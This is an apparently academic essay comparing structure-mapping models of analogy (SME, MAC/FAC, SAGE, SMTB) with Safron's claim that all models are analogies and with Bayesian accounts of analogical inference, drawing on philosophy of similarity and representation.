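SME's stages also lead to predictions about timing. When people judge whether two things are the same or different, they answer "different" fastest if the things are very unlike. In SME, such pairs yield few local matches, so the process can stop early. But people should name a specific difference faster when the things are similar. They usually name differences between features that play the same role in both things, as when two cars have different engines. SME finds these differences only after aligning the two things, and similar pairs align faster. Forbus and colleagues report that Sagi, Gentner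 and Lovett found both patterns, and say they know of no other model of analogy or similarity that predicts both.

### Loosening a match that fails

The identity rule is so strict that it can block good analogies. Suppose a learner already knows what causes heat to move, but has stored it with the relation CONDUCT instead of FLOW. The two CAUSE statements should match, but parallel connectivity requires their parts to match too, so the whole causal match fails because one statement uses FLOW and the other uses CONDUCT.

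Re-representation fixes this by changing the description. In the version that SME's designers use most, called minimal ascension, two different relations can match if a larger matching structure requires it and both belong to the same close parent category. For example, FLOW and CONDUCT might both count as kinds of TRANSFER. The larger structure has to come first, or the program would produce too many useless loose matches. The parent category also has to be close, since almost any two relations share a distant one.

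Other programs built around SME change their descriptions more drastically. Lovett and Forbus modelled a task in which people pick the odd one out of six images. CogSketch converted the drawings into descriptions of whole objects. If comparing these descriptions didn't single out one image, the model switched to describing groups of objects or the separate edges of each shape. The model solved 39 of the 45 problems, and the ones it missed were among the hardest for people.

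This partly answers Hofstadter's complaint about frozen descriptions, because the model builds its own descriptions and revises them when a comparison fails. But its designers chose the levels it could switch between, and someone must also supply the categories for minimal ascension.

### Finding a source and building a category

SME takes both situations as input, whereas a person with a problem usually has to find the source in memory. A companion program, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), models this search in two stages.

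In the first stage, the program reduces every stored situation to a list of how often each predicate occurs, such as GREATER, FLOW or LIQUID. It does the same for the present situation, then multiplies each stored list by the new one, entry by entry, and adds up the results. With raw counts (the program uses relative frequencies), the water and heat descriptions would score 5. GREATER contributes 2, because it appears twice in one and once in the other, and FLOW, LIQUID and FLAT-TOP contribute 1 each. The score takes little computation and estimates how many local matches SME would find. It ignores who does what to whom, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" are identical at this stage. Up to three situations go through to the second stage, where SME compares them properly.

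This explains why surface resemblance strongly influences what people retrieve, as in the film experiment, yet people readily reject a superficial reminding once they have thought about it. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, adds that experts are better at retrieving purely relational matches, possibly because learning the technical terms of a field helps them form the right schemas. In MAC/FAC, the terms may help because an expert who stores many different situations under the same term gives them a common predicate, so the first stage can find them with little computation.

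The model has also worked on problems that its designers didn't write. The Educational Testing Service, which runs advanced physics exams for American high-school students, tested a system that used MAC/FAC and SME to solve problems from worked examples. The system could solve equations but started with no physics equations. The testers wrote the descriptions without knowing how the system solved problems. After a few quizzes, it could transfer what it had learned to problems that changed the numbers, added irrelevant events or combined two simpler problems. These were all fairly close variations, so the test gives little evidence about analogies between distant fields.

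SAGE uses the same comparisons to build categories. It stores the first example, uses SME to compare it with the next, and merges the two into a generalisation if the score is above a preset threshold. In an example from Forbus and colleagues, a sparrow, a thrush, a starling and a finch would merge into something like "songbird". A stork might be too different and stay separate until a heron and an egret arrived, when the three would form a second cluster of tall, long-legged birds.

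SAGE also records how often each matched fact occurs. If eight of ten songbirds were brown, the generalisation would include brown with a probability of 0.8. This family of models therefore does use probabilities, but to describe the members of a category. SAGE decides whether a new bird belongs by comparing a match score to a threshold.

### A search without special treatment for higher-order relations

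SME's clusters assume that matches under higher-order relations should be kept together. *SMTB*, short for "structure-mapping with tight bounds" (Weitekamp and MacLellan, September 2026), introduced a program that drops this assumption. The program keeps the one-to-one rule and parallel connectivity, but it builds a mapping one pair of items at a time and rewards the number of connected matches without favouring deeply nested ones.

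Choosing the right pair early on is hard because a pair's value depends on pairs the program hasn't chosen yet. A crude estimate adds up every statement match the pair could support. Weitekamp and MacLellan give an example in which one pair could support four statement matches, each contributing 1/3, for a total of 4/3. Another could support only three, for a total of 1. But only two of the first pair's four matches can hold together under a one-to-one mapping, so its real value is 2/3, while all three of the second pair's matches are compatible. SMTB picks the second pair because its estimate, the "tight bound" in its name, looks one step ahead to account for such conflicts.

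Dropping the clusters also allows matches that SME forbids. When a student rewrites 4*x* + 1 = 3² as 4*x* + 1 = 9, the useful mapping pairs the two whole equations and shows that only the right-hand side has changed. SME matches the left-hand sides but can't match the whole equations, because the 3 and the 2 in 3² have no counterparts. SMTB can match the whole equations even though some of their parts are unmatched.

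Weitekamp and MacLellan compared SMTB with the fourth version of SME on 5,845 pairs of descriptions from earlier SME research. SME took about 71 seconds in total, and SMTB in its recommended setting took between 8 and 9. On pairs with fewer than 64 items, the two found mappings of nearly equal quality. On physics problems, which have large, deeply nested descriptions, SMTB scored 34–42% higher than SME on SME's own measure, even after the researchers removed every correspondence that SME would have forbidden. SMTB did slightly worse than SME on the two sets of visual problems.

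These results weaken the case for greedy merging of clusters, which had looked nearly optimal on the 56 earlier comparisons. They also raise a question about systematicity, because a program that gives no extra weight to higher-order relations can find mappings that score well on a measure that does. This is presumably because deep structures also tend to be large and well connected. People's apparent preference for higher-order relations might likewise be a preference for connectedness. The comparison included no human judgments, so it can't show which preference people have. Weitekamp and MacLellan call for experiments that separate the two, and the answer would affect which preference a Bayesian model of analogy needs to reproduce.

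### Where the theory has no probabilities

SME's scores aren't probabilities, even though the local ones lie between 0 and 1 and the formula for combining them comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a formal system for degrees of belief. Falkenhainer and colleagues write that the weights "have nothing to do with any probabilistic or evidential information" about the two situations. A score of 0.932 for beaker → coffee doesn't mean that the correspondence is 93% likely to be right. Part of that score comes from the diameter match, which the winning mapping excludes.

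The total scores are even less like probabilities. In an early version of SME, the scores of all the mappings between two situations added up to 1. Falkenhainer and colleagues dropped this rule partly because rounding errors made it unstable, and partly because it made each mapping's score depend on the other mappings, so they couldn't compare mappings from different sources. A total such as 5.99 mostly reflects how much structure matches, and large descriptions can score higher just because they are large.

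The one-to-one rule and parallel connectivity are all-or-nothing constraints. SME discards any mapping that violates either one, no matter how much other evidence supports it.

SME also doesn't estimate the probability that a candidate inference is true. The current version gives each inference two scores. Support measures how much of the mapping backs the inference, and extrapolation measures how far the inference goes beyond the mapping. Forbus and colleagues suggest that high extrapolation is good for brainstorming but bad for routine comparisons between familiar things. Both scores depend only on structure, and other programs have to check whether an inference is true.

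Suppose the water description also included the misleading fact that the flow makes the vial heavier. SME would infer that the flow of heat makes the ice cube heavier, by the same steps that produced the correct inference about temperature. The correct inference would get more support because the pressure difference and the flow both have counterparts in the target, while the false inference is supported only by the flow. But this ranking depends on the two descriptions, and SME would rank the false inference higher if it had more matching parts.

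## The argument that all models are analogies

SME finds mappings without using probabilities. Safron instead writes probability into the definition of analogy, and then argues that every model is an analogy. By "model" he means beliefs and maps as well as scientific hypotheses. The argument has five steps:

1. An analogy is any process that draws probabilistic inferences from representations. A representation is a structure whose features correspond to aspects of whatever it refers to.
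2. No representation is identical to the thing it represents.
3. Nobody knows the world directly, so people have to infer what it is like from limited observations.
4. Every model therefore matches its object imperfectly, and inferences from it are uncertain.
5. So every model is an analogy, and models vary in their similarity, metaphoricity and certainty.

This is a much wider use of "analogy" than Gentner's. Step 1 doesn't mention relations, so a program that recognises mangoes by weight, colour and shape would be drawing analogies. So would the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons that can learn to associate one stimulus with another. Safron calls association an implicit form of "Bayesian-analogical inference" because the animal responds to similar stimuli in similar ways. Yet he also writes that analogical reasoning is uniquely developed in humans, and he uses structure-mapping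 theory to describe that human form. Gentner's experiments support claims about the human form but provide little evidence about association in worms.

The argument also moves from processes to structures. Step 1 makes an analogy a process, but a map is a structure, and it is still a model when nobody is drawing inferences from it. The conclusion should be that *using* a model is analogy, which is probably what Safron means.

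### Similarity, metaphoricity and certainty

Safron defines similarity as the extent to which structures share features, compared with features they don't share, within a representational system. Similarity is relative, because it depends on how similar the other relevant analogies are. Metaphoricity is how much someone has to restructure the representations to produce an analogy of a given degree of similarity. The degree worth aiming for depends on context, including the purpose of the comparison and the limits of the system making it. Certainty applies to particular inferences or systems of inferences, and is the only one of the three that Safron calls quantitative. He gives no formula for the other two.

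A street map shares its city's street layout, but not the height of the buildings or the noise. Its metaphoricity is low because streets on the map correspond to streets in the city, and junctions to junctions, although the reader has to imagine the city shrunk and seen from above. The reader can infer with high certainty that the second left leads to the station, and with lower certainty that the road is open today.

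The water model of heat is more metaphorical, since pressure corresponds to temperature and water to heat, which isn't a substance. Water flow and heat flow share a causal structure but few ordinary properties. A learner using this analogy should be confident that a temperature difference makes heat flow, but should put almost no trust in the inference that objects gain weight as they warm.

Safron's own example is the concept of cause, which he calls an analogy with "a moderate degree of metaphoricity". He thinks causality is a high-level schema for processes that change in regular and predictable ways, according to factors such as the order of events in time and their continuity in space. He denies that it is simply an objective feature of nature. For example, to see causation both when a stone breaks a window and when a drought raises the price of bread, a person has to ignore the glass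 and the bakeries and keep only the pattern of one change regularly leading to another.

It isn't clear why this counts as moderate. The stone touches the window, but the drought never touches the bread, so the drought case seems to need more restructuring. Safron gives no scale for comparing the two. The source and target are also hard to identify, because the comparison is between many observations and a schema that summarises them.

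SME, by contrast, starts with CAUSE as a ready-made relation. If every use of CAUSE were itself an analogy, Safron would face the same regress as Hofstadter. He could reply that people build the schema from experience and then use it ready-made, but then applying it may not be an analogy in the strict sense.

### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

The conclusion hardly depends on steps 2 and 3. The definition in step 1 doesn't require a representation to differ from its object, so even a perfect copy would qualify. Step 3 ensures only that the inferences are probabilistic. Few people would call something a model unless its features corresponded to something and they could draw inferences from it. Safron's definition of analogy is therefore close to an ordinary definition of using a model, and his conclusion is true mostly by stipulation.

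Stipulations can be useful, as when grouping whales with cows instead of cod leads people to expect that whales have lungs and produce milk. Safron's grouping would be useful in the same way if everything he calls an analogy had something else in common, such as a process in the brain. But that is an empirical claim, which a definition can't establish.

The definition excludes the word "dog", which refers to dogs but has no features that correspond to features of a dog. It also excludes a knee-jerk reflex, which presumably involves no inference. But a thermometer counts as a representation, because the height of the liquid corresponds to the temperature, and a person who reads it is drawing an analogy. Calling this an analogy doesn't help explain how people read thermometers.

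Mathematics is a less obvious case. Safron accepts that people may have absolute confidence in the rules of logic, but says they lose complete certainty once they apply the symbols to the world. Seven plus seven is certainly 14, but two baskets counted as holding seven apples each might not hold 14 in total, because someone may have miscounted. This is a fair point about certainty, but it doesn't show that someone who adds up apples is comparing two situations.

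### Goodman on what similarity leaves out

Safron's definitions rely on similarity, a notion that the philosopher Nelson Goodman thought was nearly empty. Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, considers the natural idea that two things are more alike the more properties they share. Suppose that every class of things counts as a property. A class that contains two given things can include or leave out each of the others, so in a world of *n* things, the number of properties that any two of them share is

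$$2^{\,n-2}$$

If every set of things counted as a property, then in a world of ten things every pair would share exactly 256 properties, and a beaker would have as much in common with a sonnet as with another beaker.

Counting only important properties doesn't solve the problem, because importance changes with the context. Goodman imagines three glasses. The first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and the third water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike, but someone who is thirsty should group the first with the third. Goodman concludes that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled", and that once someone names the shared property, the word "similar" adds nothing.

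He makes the same point about prediction. If the measurements so far lie on a straight line, the next one might continue the line. But the same measurements also lie on countless curves, and any next value would resemble the earlier ones in lying on one of those curves. So the principle that the future will resemble the past doesn't favour any particular prediction. This is a problem for any account that justifies analogical inferences by similarity alone. A Bayesian would use the prior to choose between the line and the curves.

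Safron's definition contains part of a reply, because it counts shared features only "within a representational system". A person or program doesn't represent every possible class, so the number of shared features can be finite and differ from pair to pair. The psychologist Amos Tversky built a theory of similarity on this basis in *Features of Similarity* (1977), proposing that shared features increase similarity, distinctive features reduce it, and both can be weighted.

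Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, adapted this theory to scientific models. With equal weights, his measure for a model *m* and a target *t* simplifies to

$$S(m,t)=\frac{|M\cap T|}{|M\cap T|+|M-T|+|T-M|}$$

where *M* and *T* are the sets of features that the model and the target have. The three terms in the denominator count the features that both share, those that only the model has and those that only the target has. Weisberg also separates attributes, such as patterns in a system's behaviour, from the mechanisms that produce them.

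His example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which used dimes and nickels on a chessboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. This rule represents only a mild preference, but it is enough to produce a heavily segregated board.

Suppose someone compares the model with Philadelphia using six features. Both have segregated neighbourhoods, and in both small clusters grow into larger ones. Only the model has a perfectly regular grid and a single rule that everyone follows, while only the city has house prices and mortgage lending that affect where people live. The similarity is 2/6. If the modeller cares only about reproducing the attributes, the three mechanisms (the single rule, the prices and the lending) no longer count, and the similarity rises to 2/3. So similarity can have a definite value once a purpose fixes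 the features and weights.

Goodman could reply that choosing the features and weights is the hard part. Weisberg agrees that this choice comes before the measurement and depends on context and earlier scientific practice. Khosrowi, in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, also asks what it means to share a feature. A model and its target might have identical features, quantitatively close ones or merely similar ones, and Khosrowi finds significant problems with each reading. The last reading defines similarity in terms of similarity. An analogy between pressure and temperature illustrates the problem, because the two quantities aren't identical and no number measures how close they are.

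Psychologists have tried to explain how people fill Goodman's blank. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argue that comparing two things systematically helps determine which respects matter. They describe an experiment in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the context was pets than when no explicit context was given. Age matters too. A five-year-old typically explains "a cloud is like a sponge" by saying that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back later. In both cases, the basis of comparison changes in ways that researchers can study and predict.

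Poth (2023), in *Same but Different*, goes further and treats feature selection as probabilistic inference. On this account, similarity depends on the set of alternatives, and a rational agent prefers features that are rare or that vary a lot between contexts. Tversky noticed that "real" is useless for classifying actual animals but becomes informative when mermaids and centaurs are added to the set. Poth's account explains this effect, whereas Tversky's theory only adjusts the weights to fit it.

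If Poth's account is right, it supports the view that analogy and Bayesian inference are compatible. It gives less support to the claim that analogy is the core of cognition, because it makes similarity depend on probabilistic inference.

### Suárez on what makes something a representation

Even a precise measure of similarity might not explain why one thing represents another. Goodman pointed out that a dime closely resembles another dime without being a picture of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Representation* describes Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and doesn't intend anything.

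The philosopher Mauricio Suárez has made several arguments of this kind against theories of scientific models. In *Scientific Representation* (2003), he accepts that people often use similarity to represent things but denies that similarity is what makes something a representation. A follow-up paper, *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, uses the example of an engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge in Scotland. The graph represents the bridge but not vice versa, although each resembles the other. And the same spiral staircase, without changing shape, can represent either a spring or the structure of DNA, depending on how people use it.

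Weighting similarity can resolve part of this problem. Tversky's subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea, and unequal weights can reproduce that asymmetry. But everything is still perfectly similar to itself, whereas most things don't represent themselves.

Another reply, from the philosopher Ronald Giere, is that a model represents something when a person proposes, for some purpose, that the two are similar in particular respects. The proposal can be false, so a model can misrepresent its target. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the person's intentions then explain why the model is a representation, and similarity only helps determine whether it is accurate.

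Suárez proposes two minimal conditions for A to represent B. The way people use A must direct them to B, and A must allow competent, informed users to draw specific inferences about B. Suppose someone lets a sheet of paper stand for the sea and two pens stand for ships. Moving the pens shows that the ships' paths can cross and that the ships may collide. If the pens stood for the sea and the paper for the ships, no one could draw those conclusions. The second condition is close to Safron's view that inference is central to using a representation. But Suárez allows any kind of reasoning, including deduction and induction, and mentions analogy as one kind among others.

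Safron's definition already assumes that representations refer to something, so he can avoid most of Suárez's objections. He uses similarity to judge how good a model is, based on how closely its predictions resemble what people observe. A theory of caloric, for example, can then be about heat and still be wrong.

If we accept this reply, analogy no longer explains representation. If a structure must already refer to something before it can take part in an analogy, some more basic ability has to supply the reference. Scientists can supply it for their models by deciding what the models stand for. The philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen even argue that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. But there is nobody inside the brain to stipulate what its structures represent.

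Safron suggests that mental representations could get their meaning from how they influence an organism's interactions with other systems. Astobiza, in *Neural representations*, similarly argues that Suárez's account is insufficient for neural representations, whose content depends partly on their physical and functional properties. Astobiza also disputes Suárez's arguments against similarity. Even so, Safron's suggestion makes the control of behaviour more basic than analogy.

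### What metaphoricity can and cannot distinguish

Safron could defend the claim that all models are analogies by emphasising that they differ in degree. Everything in a kitchen has a temperature, but cooks still distinguish hot from cold. Similarly, the street map and the water model could both be analogies but differ greatly in how metaphorical they are.

This also partly answers Goodman. Almost any two things can be made similar by redescribing them, but some pairs need much more redescription than others. One could estimate metaphoricity by counting how many relations SME has to loosen before a mapping reaches a chosen score. The count is 0 if both descriptions use FLOW, and 1 if one of them uses CONDUCT instead. The result would depend on how a person stores the two situations, which seems right, because a physicist with a general concept of transfer should find the comparison less metaphorical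 than a beginner would.

However, metaphoricity doesn't separate strict analogy from other thinking. The analogy "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" depends entirely on a relation, but someone who already knows that relation needs little or no restructuring to see the match. Recognising a friend after twenty years might require a lot of restructuring but need not involve mapping one situation onto another.

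Gentner's distinction between attributes ("is red") and relations ("is larger than") is more useful here. Even if one process produces both analogy and ordinary similarity, as Gentner and Markman propose, the two differ in what the things being compared share. Safron could add the proportion of relational matches as a fourth dimension. The interesting question would then be how much of human thinking depends mainly on relations, which we can't answer with the argument from definitions.

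### Predictive coding and the body

Safron's more substantial claim is that one process in the cortex may carry out both kinds of inference. He bases this on predictive coding, the theory that the brain's core function is to minimise errors in its predictions (reviewed in Millidge, 2021, *Predictive Coding*). In the standard version, higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send back the part of the signal that the predictions missed.

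Safron proposes that the cortex does structure mapping in this way. Suppose a thirsty person imagines drinking tea. The imagined scene aligns with the present one in many respects, but the present one has no hot water. That difference identifies a smaller goal, boiling water. Comparing this goal with the present scene reveals another difference, an empty kettle, and so on down to the movement of a hand. Planning would then consist of reducing the differences between two aligned representations at several levels at once.

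He also describes a possible mechanism. The cortex contains minicolumns, small groups of about 80 to 100 neurons. When a minicolumn's inputs match a prediction, inhibitory cells keep most of it quiet. When enough unexpected inputs arrive, the whole column becomes active and sends a cascade of predictions to connected columns. If overall activity falls, brain areas that release chemicals called neuromodulators become less inhibited, and these chemicals strengthen the connections that produced the successful predictions.

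A brain that learned only to reduce its own activity might do nothing. Safron answers that hunger and other bodily needs generate error signals that persist until the animal acts.

His evidence is indirect. Minicolumns look much alike across brain areas and across mammals, which suggests that they might run a common algorithm. Brain-imaging studies find that the prefrontal cortex is active during analogical reasoning, and a network analysis of connections in rhesus monkeys identified it as a central hub. Safron also sees support in the fact that people can redescribe structure mapping in terms of neuroscience and machine learning, although its designers had neither biology nor probability in mind. But a common algorithm might not be structure mapping, and knowing where the brain is active doesn't tell us which computation it performs.

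Safron's four-step mechanism also doesn't explain how minicolumns would find one-to-one correspondences or keep track of which object flows into which. Calculating a prediction error requires matching parts of the prediction to parts of the input. Position can settle the match for a line in an image, but in an analogy between water and heat, finding what corresponds to what is the main problem. Safron presents his proposal conditionally, writing "if cortex automatically performs structure mapping", and reports no experiment that tests it.

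Later research on predictive coding hasn't established this further step. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes early support from the visual cortex, where some neurons respond strongly to a short line but less to a longer one. According to the theory, this is because a longer line is easier to predict from its surroundings and so leaves less error. The same review says that many aspects of the theory still need experimental support, including whether the cortex can represent how its uncertainties about different things are related. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) reports that predictive coding and related theories have since explained a wide variety of neural and cognitive phenomena. These successes don't show that the cortex aligns relational structures, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested that directly. A good test would vary how well two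 situations' relations matched while keeping their surface features equally predictable, and check whether the error signals changed.

Safron's second proposal is that the body supplies a learner's first priors. Both a Bayesian learner and a program like SAGE need some initial way of describing the world, or they face too many possibilities to search. Many developmental psychologists attribute this starting point to innate knowledge of objects and other basic matters, but Safron thinks brain development is too unpredictable for genes to specify detailed representations in the cortex. His proposal draws on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's work on how bodily experience shapes thought.

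On this view, an infant's own body is the first object it understands. The infant pays attention to its body because the body is directly tied to reward and discomfort. It then partly generalises from its body to other things, sometimes wrongly. For example, an infant that has felt its hand push a toy might use that experience as the source for understanding how one ball pushes another. This would be an analogy in the strict sense, and a plausible origin for the concept of cause.

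Safron says only that this account can "potentially explain" what infants know. An infant could also learn about pushing by watching objects collide, or could have an innate expectation that objects move when hit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare infants of the same age who have seen similar events but differ in how much they have practised moving objects. If Safron is right, the more practised infants should understand collisions better, and their mistakes should reflect what their bodies can do.

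## Translating analogy into Bayesian inference, and back

Safron claims that analogy and Bayesian inference translate into each other, and that the only difference is "whether or not probabilities are explicitly calculated". He doesn't derive either translation. Translating analogy into Bayesian inference is so easy that it proves little by itself. The best attempt at the reverse translation applies to a kind of analogy that involves no search for a mapping.

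### A probability for each mapping

To bring an analogy under Bayes' rule, one can treat each possible mapping as a hypothesis. This requires an addition to structure-mapping theory, because pairing the beaker with the coffee implies nothing, on its own, about what the coffee will do. To have a likelihood, the mapping must also include the claim that the target behaves as the source does, once each part of the source is replaced by its counterpart.

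Each mapping *m* then has a prior *P*(*m*) and a likelihood *P*(*d* | *m*), where *d* stands for the known facts about the target, and Bayes' rule gives its posterior *P*(*m* | *d*). To find the probability of some further fact *q*, the reasoner works out how probable each mapping makes it, then averages these values, weighting each by the posterior of its mapping:

$$P(q \mid d) = \sum_m P(q \mid m, d)\,P(m \mid d)$$

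(Battleday and Griffiths (2020), in *Analogy as Nonparametric Bayesian Inference over Relational Systems*, use a sum of this form over remembered situations.)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A learner understands how water flows from a beaker to a vial but knows nothing about heat. A metal bar joins a cup of coffee to an ice cube, and a thermometer shows that the coffee has started to cool. The learner must judge whether heat is flowing from the coffee to the ice.

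The learner considers three hypotheses. The first is the correct mapping, in which the coffee corresponds to the beaker and the ice cube to the vial. The second is the reversed mapping, in which the ice cube corresponds to the beaker, so heat should flow from the ice to the coffee. The third is that water and heat share no structure, so knowing about water doesn't help predict heat flow.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the coffee cooling | Posterior | Probability that heat flows from coffee to ice |
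|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right mapping | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Reversed mapping | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| No shared structure | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18, 0.02 and 0.30. These add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives posteriors of 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60. Before the learner reads the thermometer, the probability of heat flowing to the ice is (0.2 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.05) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.50. Afterwards it is (0.36 × 0.95) + (0.04 × 0.05) + (0.60 × 0.5), or about 0.64. For simplicity, this assumes that the reading affects the prediction only by changing the probabilities of the three hypotheses.

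The reading leaves the probability of "no shared structure" at 0.60, so the prediction rises only because probability moves from the reversed mapping to the right one. A second, independent piece of evidence with the same likelihoods would raise the probability of the right mapping to about 0.52 and the prediction to about 0.73.

A learner who picked the better of the two mappings and relied on it alone, as SME does, would put the probability of heat flow at 0.95. A learner who picked the most probable of the three hypotheses would choose "no shared structure" and leave that probability at 0.5. If "no shared structure" were ruled out from the start, each mapping would have a prior probability of 0.5, and the probability of heat flow would end up at 0.86.

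A Bayesian model can easily include the strict rules of structure mapping by giving a prior of zero to any mapping that breaks the one-to-one rule or parallel connectivity. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so this has the same effect as discarding the mapping. A very small prior would turn the rules into strong preferences instead.

### How any match score becomes a probability

There is a much quicker way to get probabilities for mappings. Take any program that gives each mapping *m* a match score *s*(*m*), and define

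$$P(m) = \frac{e^{s(m)}}{\sum_{m'} e^{s(m')}}$$

The results are all positive and add up to 1. If two mappings score 4 and 2, for example, their exponentials are about 54.6 and 7.4, so their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. A program that always chooses the mapping with the higher score now looks like a reasoner who always chooses the more probable hypothesis.

The formula produces probabilities from any score, even a count of the vowels in each mapping's description. The probabilities also depend on the score's units. Doubling the scores to 8 and 4 doesn't change which mapping is better, but the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, so two excellent mappings get the same probabilities as two terrible ones if the gap between their scores is the same. Flaws in the score also carry over to the probabilities. SME's rules can give the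 pressure and diameter mappings equal scores, and the formula would then assign 0.5 to each.

Some published Bayesian models of analogy come close to this kind of relabelling. *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping* (Lu, Ichien and Holyoak, 2022) describes a program, PAM, that applies Bayes' rule to mappings between two networks of concepts. The prior favours mappings that pair each concept with exactly one other. The likelihood should be the probability of the two networks given the mapping, but Lu and colleagues define its logarithm as a similarity score. This score is the sum of the similarities between paired relations, plus a weighted sum of the similarities between paired concepts.

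*Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping* (Webb, Fu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to images with a program called visiPAM. The program matches the parts of objects, such as the legs of a chair and the legs of a dog, using a weighted average of how similar the parts are and how similar their spatial relations are. This time the score is presented as the likelihood itself and not its logarithm, although strictly it can't be a likelihood, because the similarities are cosines, which can be negative. This makes no practical difference, since both programs look for the mapping that maximises a score plus the logarithm of the prior.

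The prior also changes while the programs run. At first the programs let each part match several others to some degree, then gradually enforce one-to-one matches. This is a sensible way to search, since two objects with ten parts each have about 3.6 million possible one-to-one mappings. But a prior is what someone believed before seeing the evidence, so it can't depend on how long the search has run.

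VisiPAM nevertheless does well as a model of human judgments. Webb and colleagues showed 41 students 192 pairs of images of chairs and animals. The first image in each pair had two coloured markers, and the students put markers in the corresponding places on the second. VisiPAM's markers were 29 pixels on average from the students' mean placement, while the students' own markers were 20 pixels from it. VisiPAM also tended to be further from the mean on problems where the students disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.56 when visiPAM used only the parts and 0.15 when it used only their relations.

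These results support the similarity score, but they don't test the probabilities, because Webb and colleagues used only the strongest match for each part. Some of their problems would make a good test. When the students mapped a chair onto a horse, some matched the chair's back to the horse's head and others matched it to the horse's back. If visiPAM's numbers are real probabilities, they should predict roughly how many people choose each answer, or how confident people are in their choice.

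### Priors and likelihoods that don't depend on the score

The translation becomes informative when the priors and likelihoods have some justification other than the match score. In the heat example, the likelihood could come from the source. If the learner had run ten trials with water, and the level in the higher-pressure vessel had fallen in nine of them, the learner would have a reason to expect the coffee to cool with a probability of 0.9 if the mapping is right. The priors could come from how often similar comparisons had worked in the past. The answer of 0.64 would then be a prediction that researchers could test by checking whether people are about that confident and whether inferences of this kind are right about 64% of the time.

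A learner can also use likelihoods with an independent basis to choose between the pressure and diameter mappings when their scores are tied. Suppose the learner notices that heat flows more slowly as the coffee and the ice approach the same temperature. The pressure mapping gives the learner reason to expect this, because water slows down as the pressures even out. The diameter mapping doesn't, because the widths of the beaker and the vial don't change. If the likelihood of the observation is 0.9 under the pressure mapping and 0.2 under the diameter mapping, and the priors are equal, the pressure mapping has a posterior of 0.82.

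*Ranking relations using analogies in biological and information networks* (2009) shows how a prior can come from data. The method starts with linked pairs of objects and ranks other pairs by how well they fit the same pattern. It treats the relation as an unknown function that predicts from two objects' features whether they are linked. It uses Bayes' rule to learn about this function from the known pairs, then averages over the possible functions instead of choosing one. The prior is based on which pairs in the data are linked and which aren't. However, the method compares pairs of objects and doesn't search for a mapping between larger situations.

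A good translation should also explain systematicity. Safron suggests in a footnote that Bayesian model selection could do this, but doesn't show how. One possible argument compares two mappings that each match three relations. If the relations belong to a single causal system, the mapping needs only one assumption, that the target shares the system. A mapping that matches three unconnected relations needs three assumptions. If every assumption has a prior probability of 0.2, and the three separate ones are independent, the priors are 0.2 for the connected mapping and 0.2³ = 0.008 for the other. The connected mapping therefore starts out 25 times as probable.

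This argument works only if connected relations tend to occur together in the world, so that a target with one of them probably has the others. If they didn't, there would be no Bayesian reason to prefer systematic mappings, and people who preferred them would be making a mistake. That would count against the claim that analogy and Bayesian inference perform the same task.

### From Bayes' rule to four-term analogies

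The quickest translation in the other direction takes one line. Prade and Richard (2026), in *From Numerical Proportions to Analogical Proportions Between Probabilities*, point out that Bayes' rule is itself a proportion, like "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4". In the example of clouds and rain, the overall probability of grey clouds is 0.42 and the prior for rain is 0.2. The probability of clouds given rain is 0.9, and the probability of rain given clouds is about 0.43. Then

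$$\frac{P(\text{clouds})}{P(\text{rain})} = \frac{P(\text{clouds} \mid \text{rain})}{P(\text{rain} \mid \text{clouds})} = 2.1$$

But anyone can rearrange any equation between two products this way, even 2 × 6 = 3 × 4. The rearrangement doesn't make multiplication a form of analogy, so it can't show that Bayesian inference is one. Prade and Richard don't claim that it is, and they note that classification by analogical proportions uses a different mechanism from Bayesian classification.

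Murena (2026), in *Proportional Analogies on Probability Distributions via Bayesian Updating*, makes a more substantial proposal. The paper, from August 2026, uses Bayesian updates to define when "A is to B as C is to D" holds between four probability distributions. Researchers usually expect such a relation to satisfy three postulates, which formalise ideas from Aristotle:

- **Reflexivity:** A is to B as A is to B.
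- **Symmetry:** If A is to B as C is to D, then C is to D as A is to B.
- **Central permutation:** If A is to B as C is to D, then A is to C as B is to D.

The third postulate is natural for numbers, since "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" implies "3 is to 2 as 6 is to 4". It is less natural for words. "Hot is to cold as love is to hate" makes sense, but "hot is to love as cold is to hate" is puzzling.

In Murena's definition, an observation links two distributions if updating at least one of them on it produces the other. A is to B as C is to D if one observation links A with B and C with D, and another links A with C and B with D. An "observation" can be a whole set of data, or no data at all. The definition satisfies the three postulates as long as each pair of distributions under consideration has an observation that links it.

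Murena's main theorem concerns exponential families, a large class that includes bell curves and many other standard distributions. Each distribution in such a family has natural parameters, written η. These are numbers that specify the distribution, and they are convenient because updating on a suitable kind of observation just adds something to them. If there are observations that link A with B and A with C, the analogy holds exactly when

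$$\eta_B - \eta_A = \eta_D - \eta_C$$

or when D is the same as A and C is the same as B. This reversed case has the form "A is to B as B is to A". It counts as valid because the definition ignores the direction of the updates.

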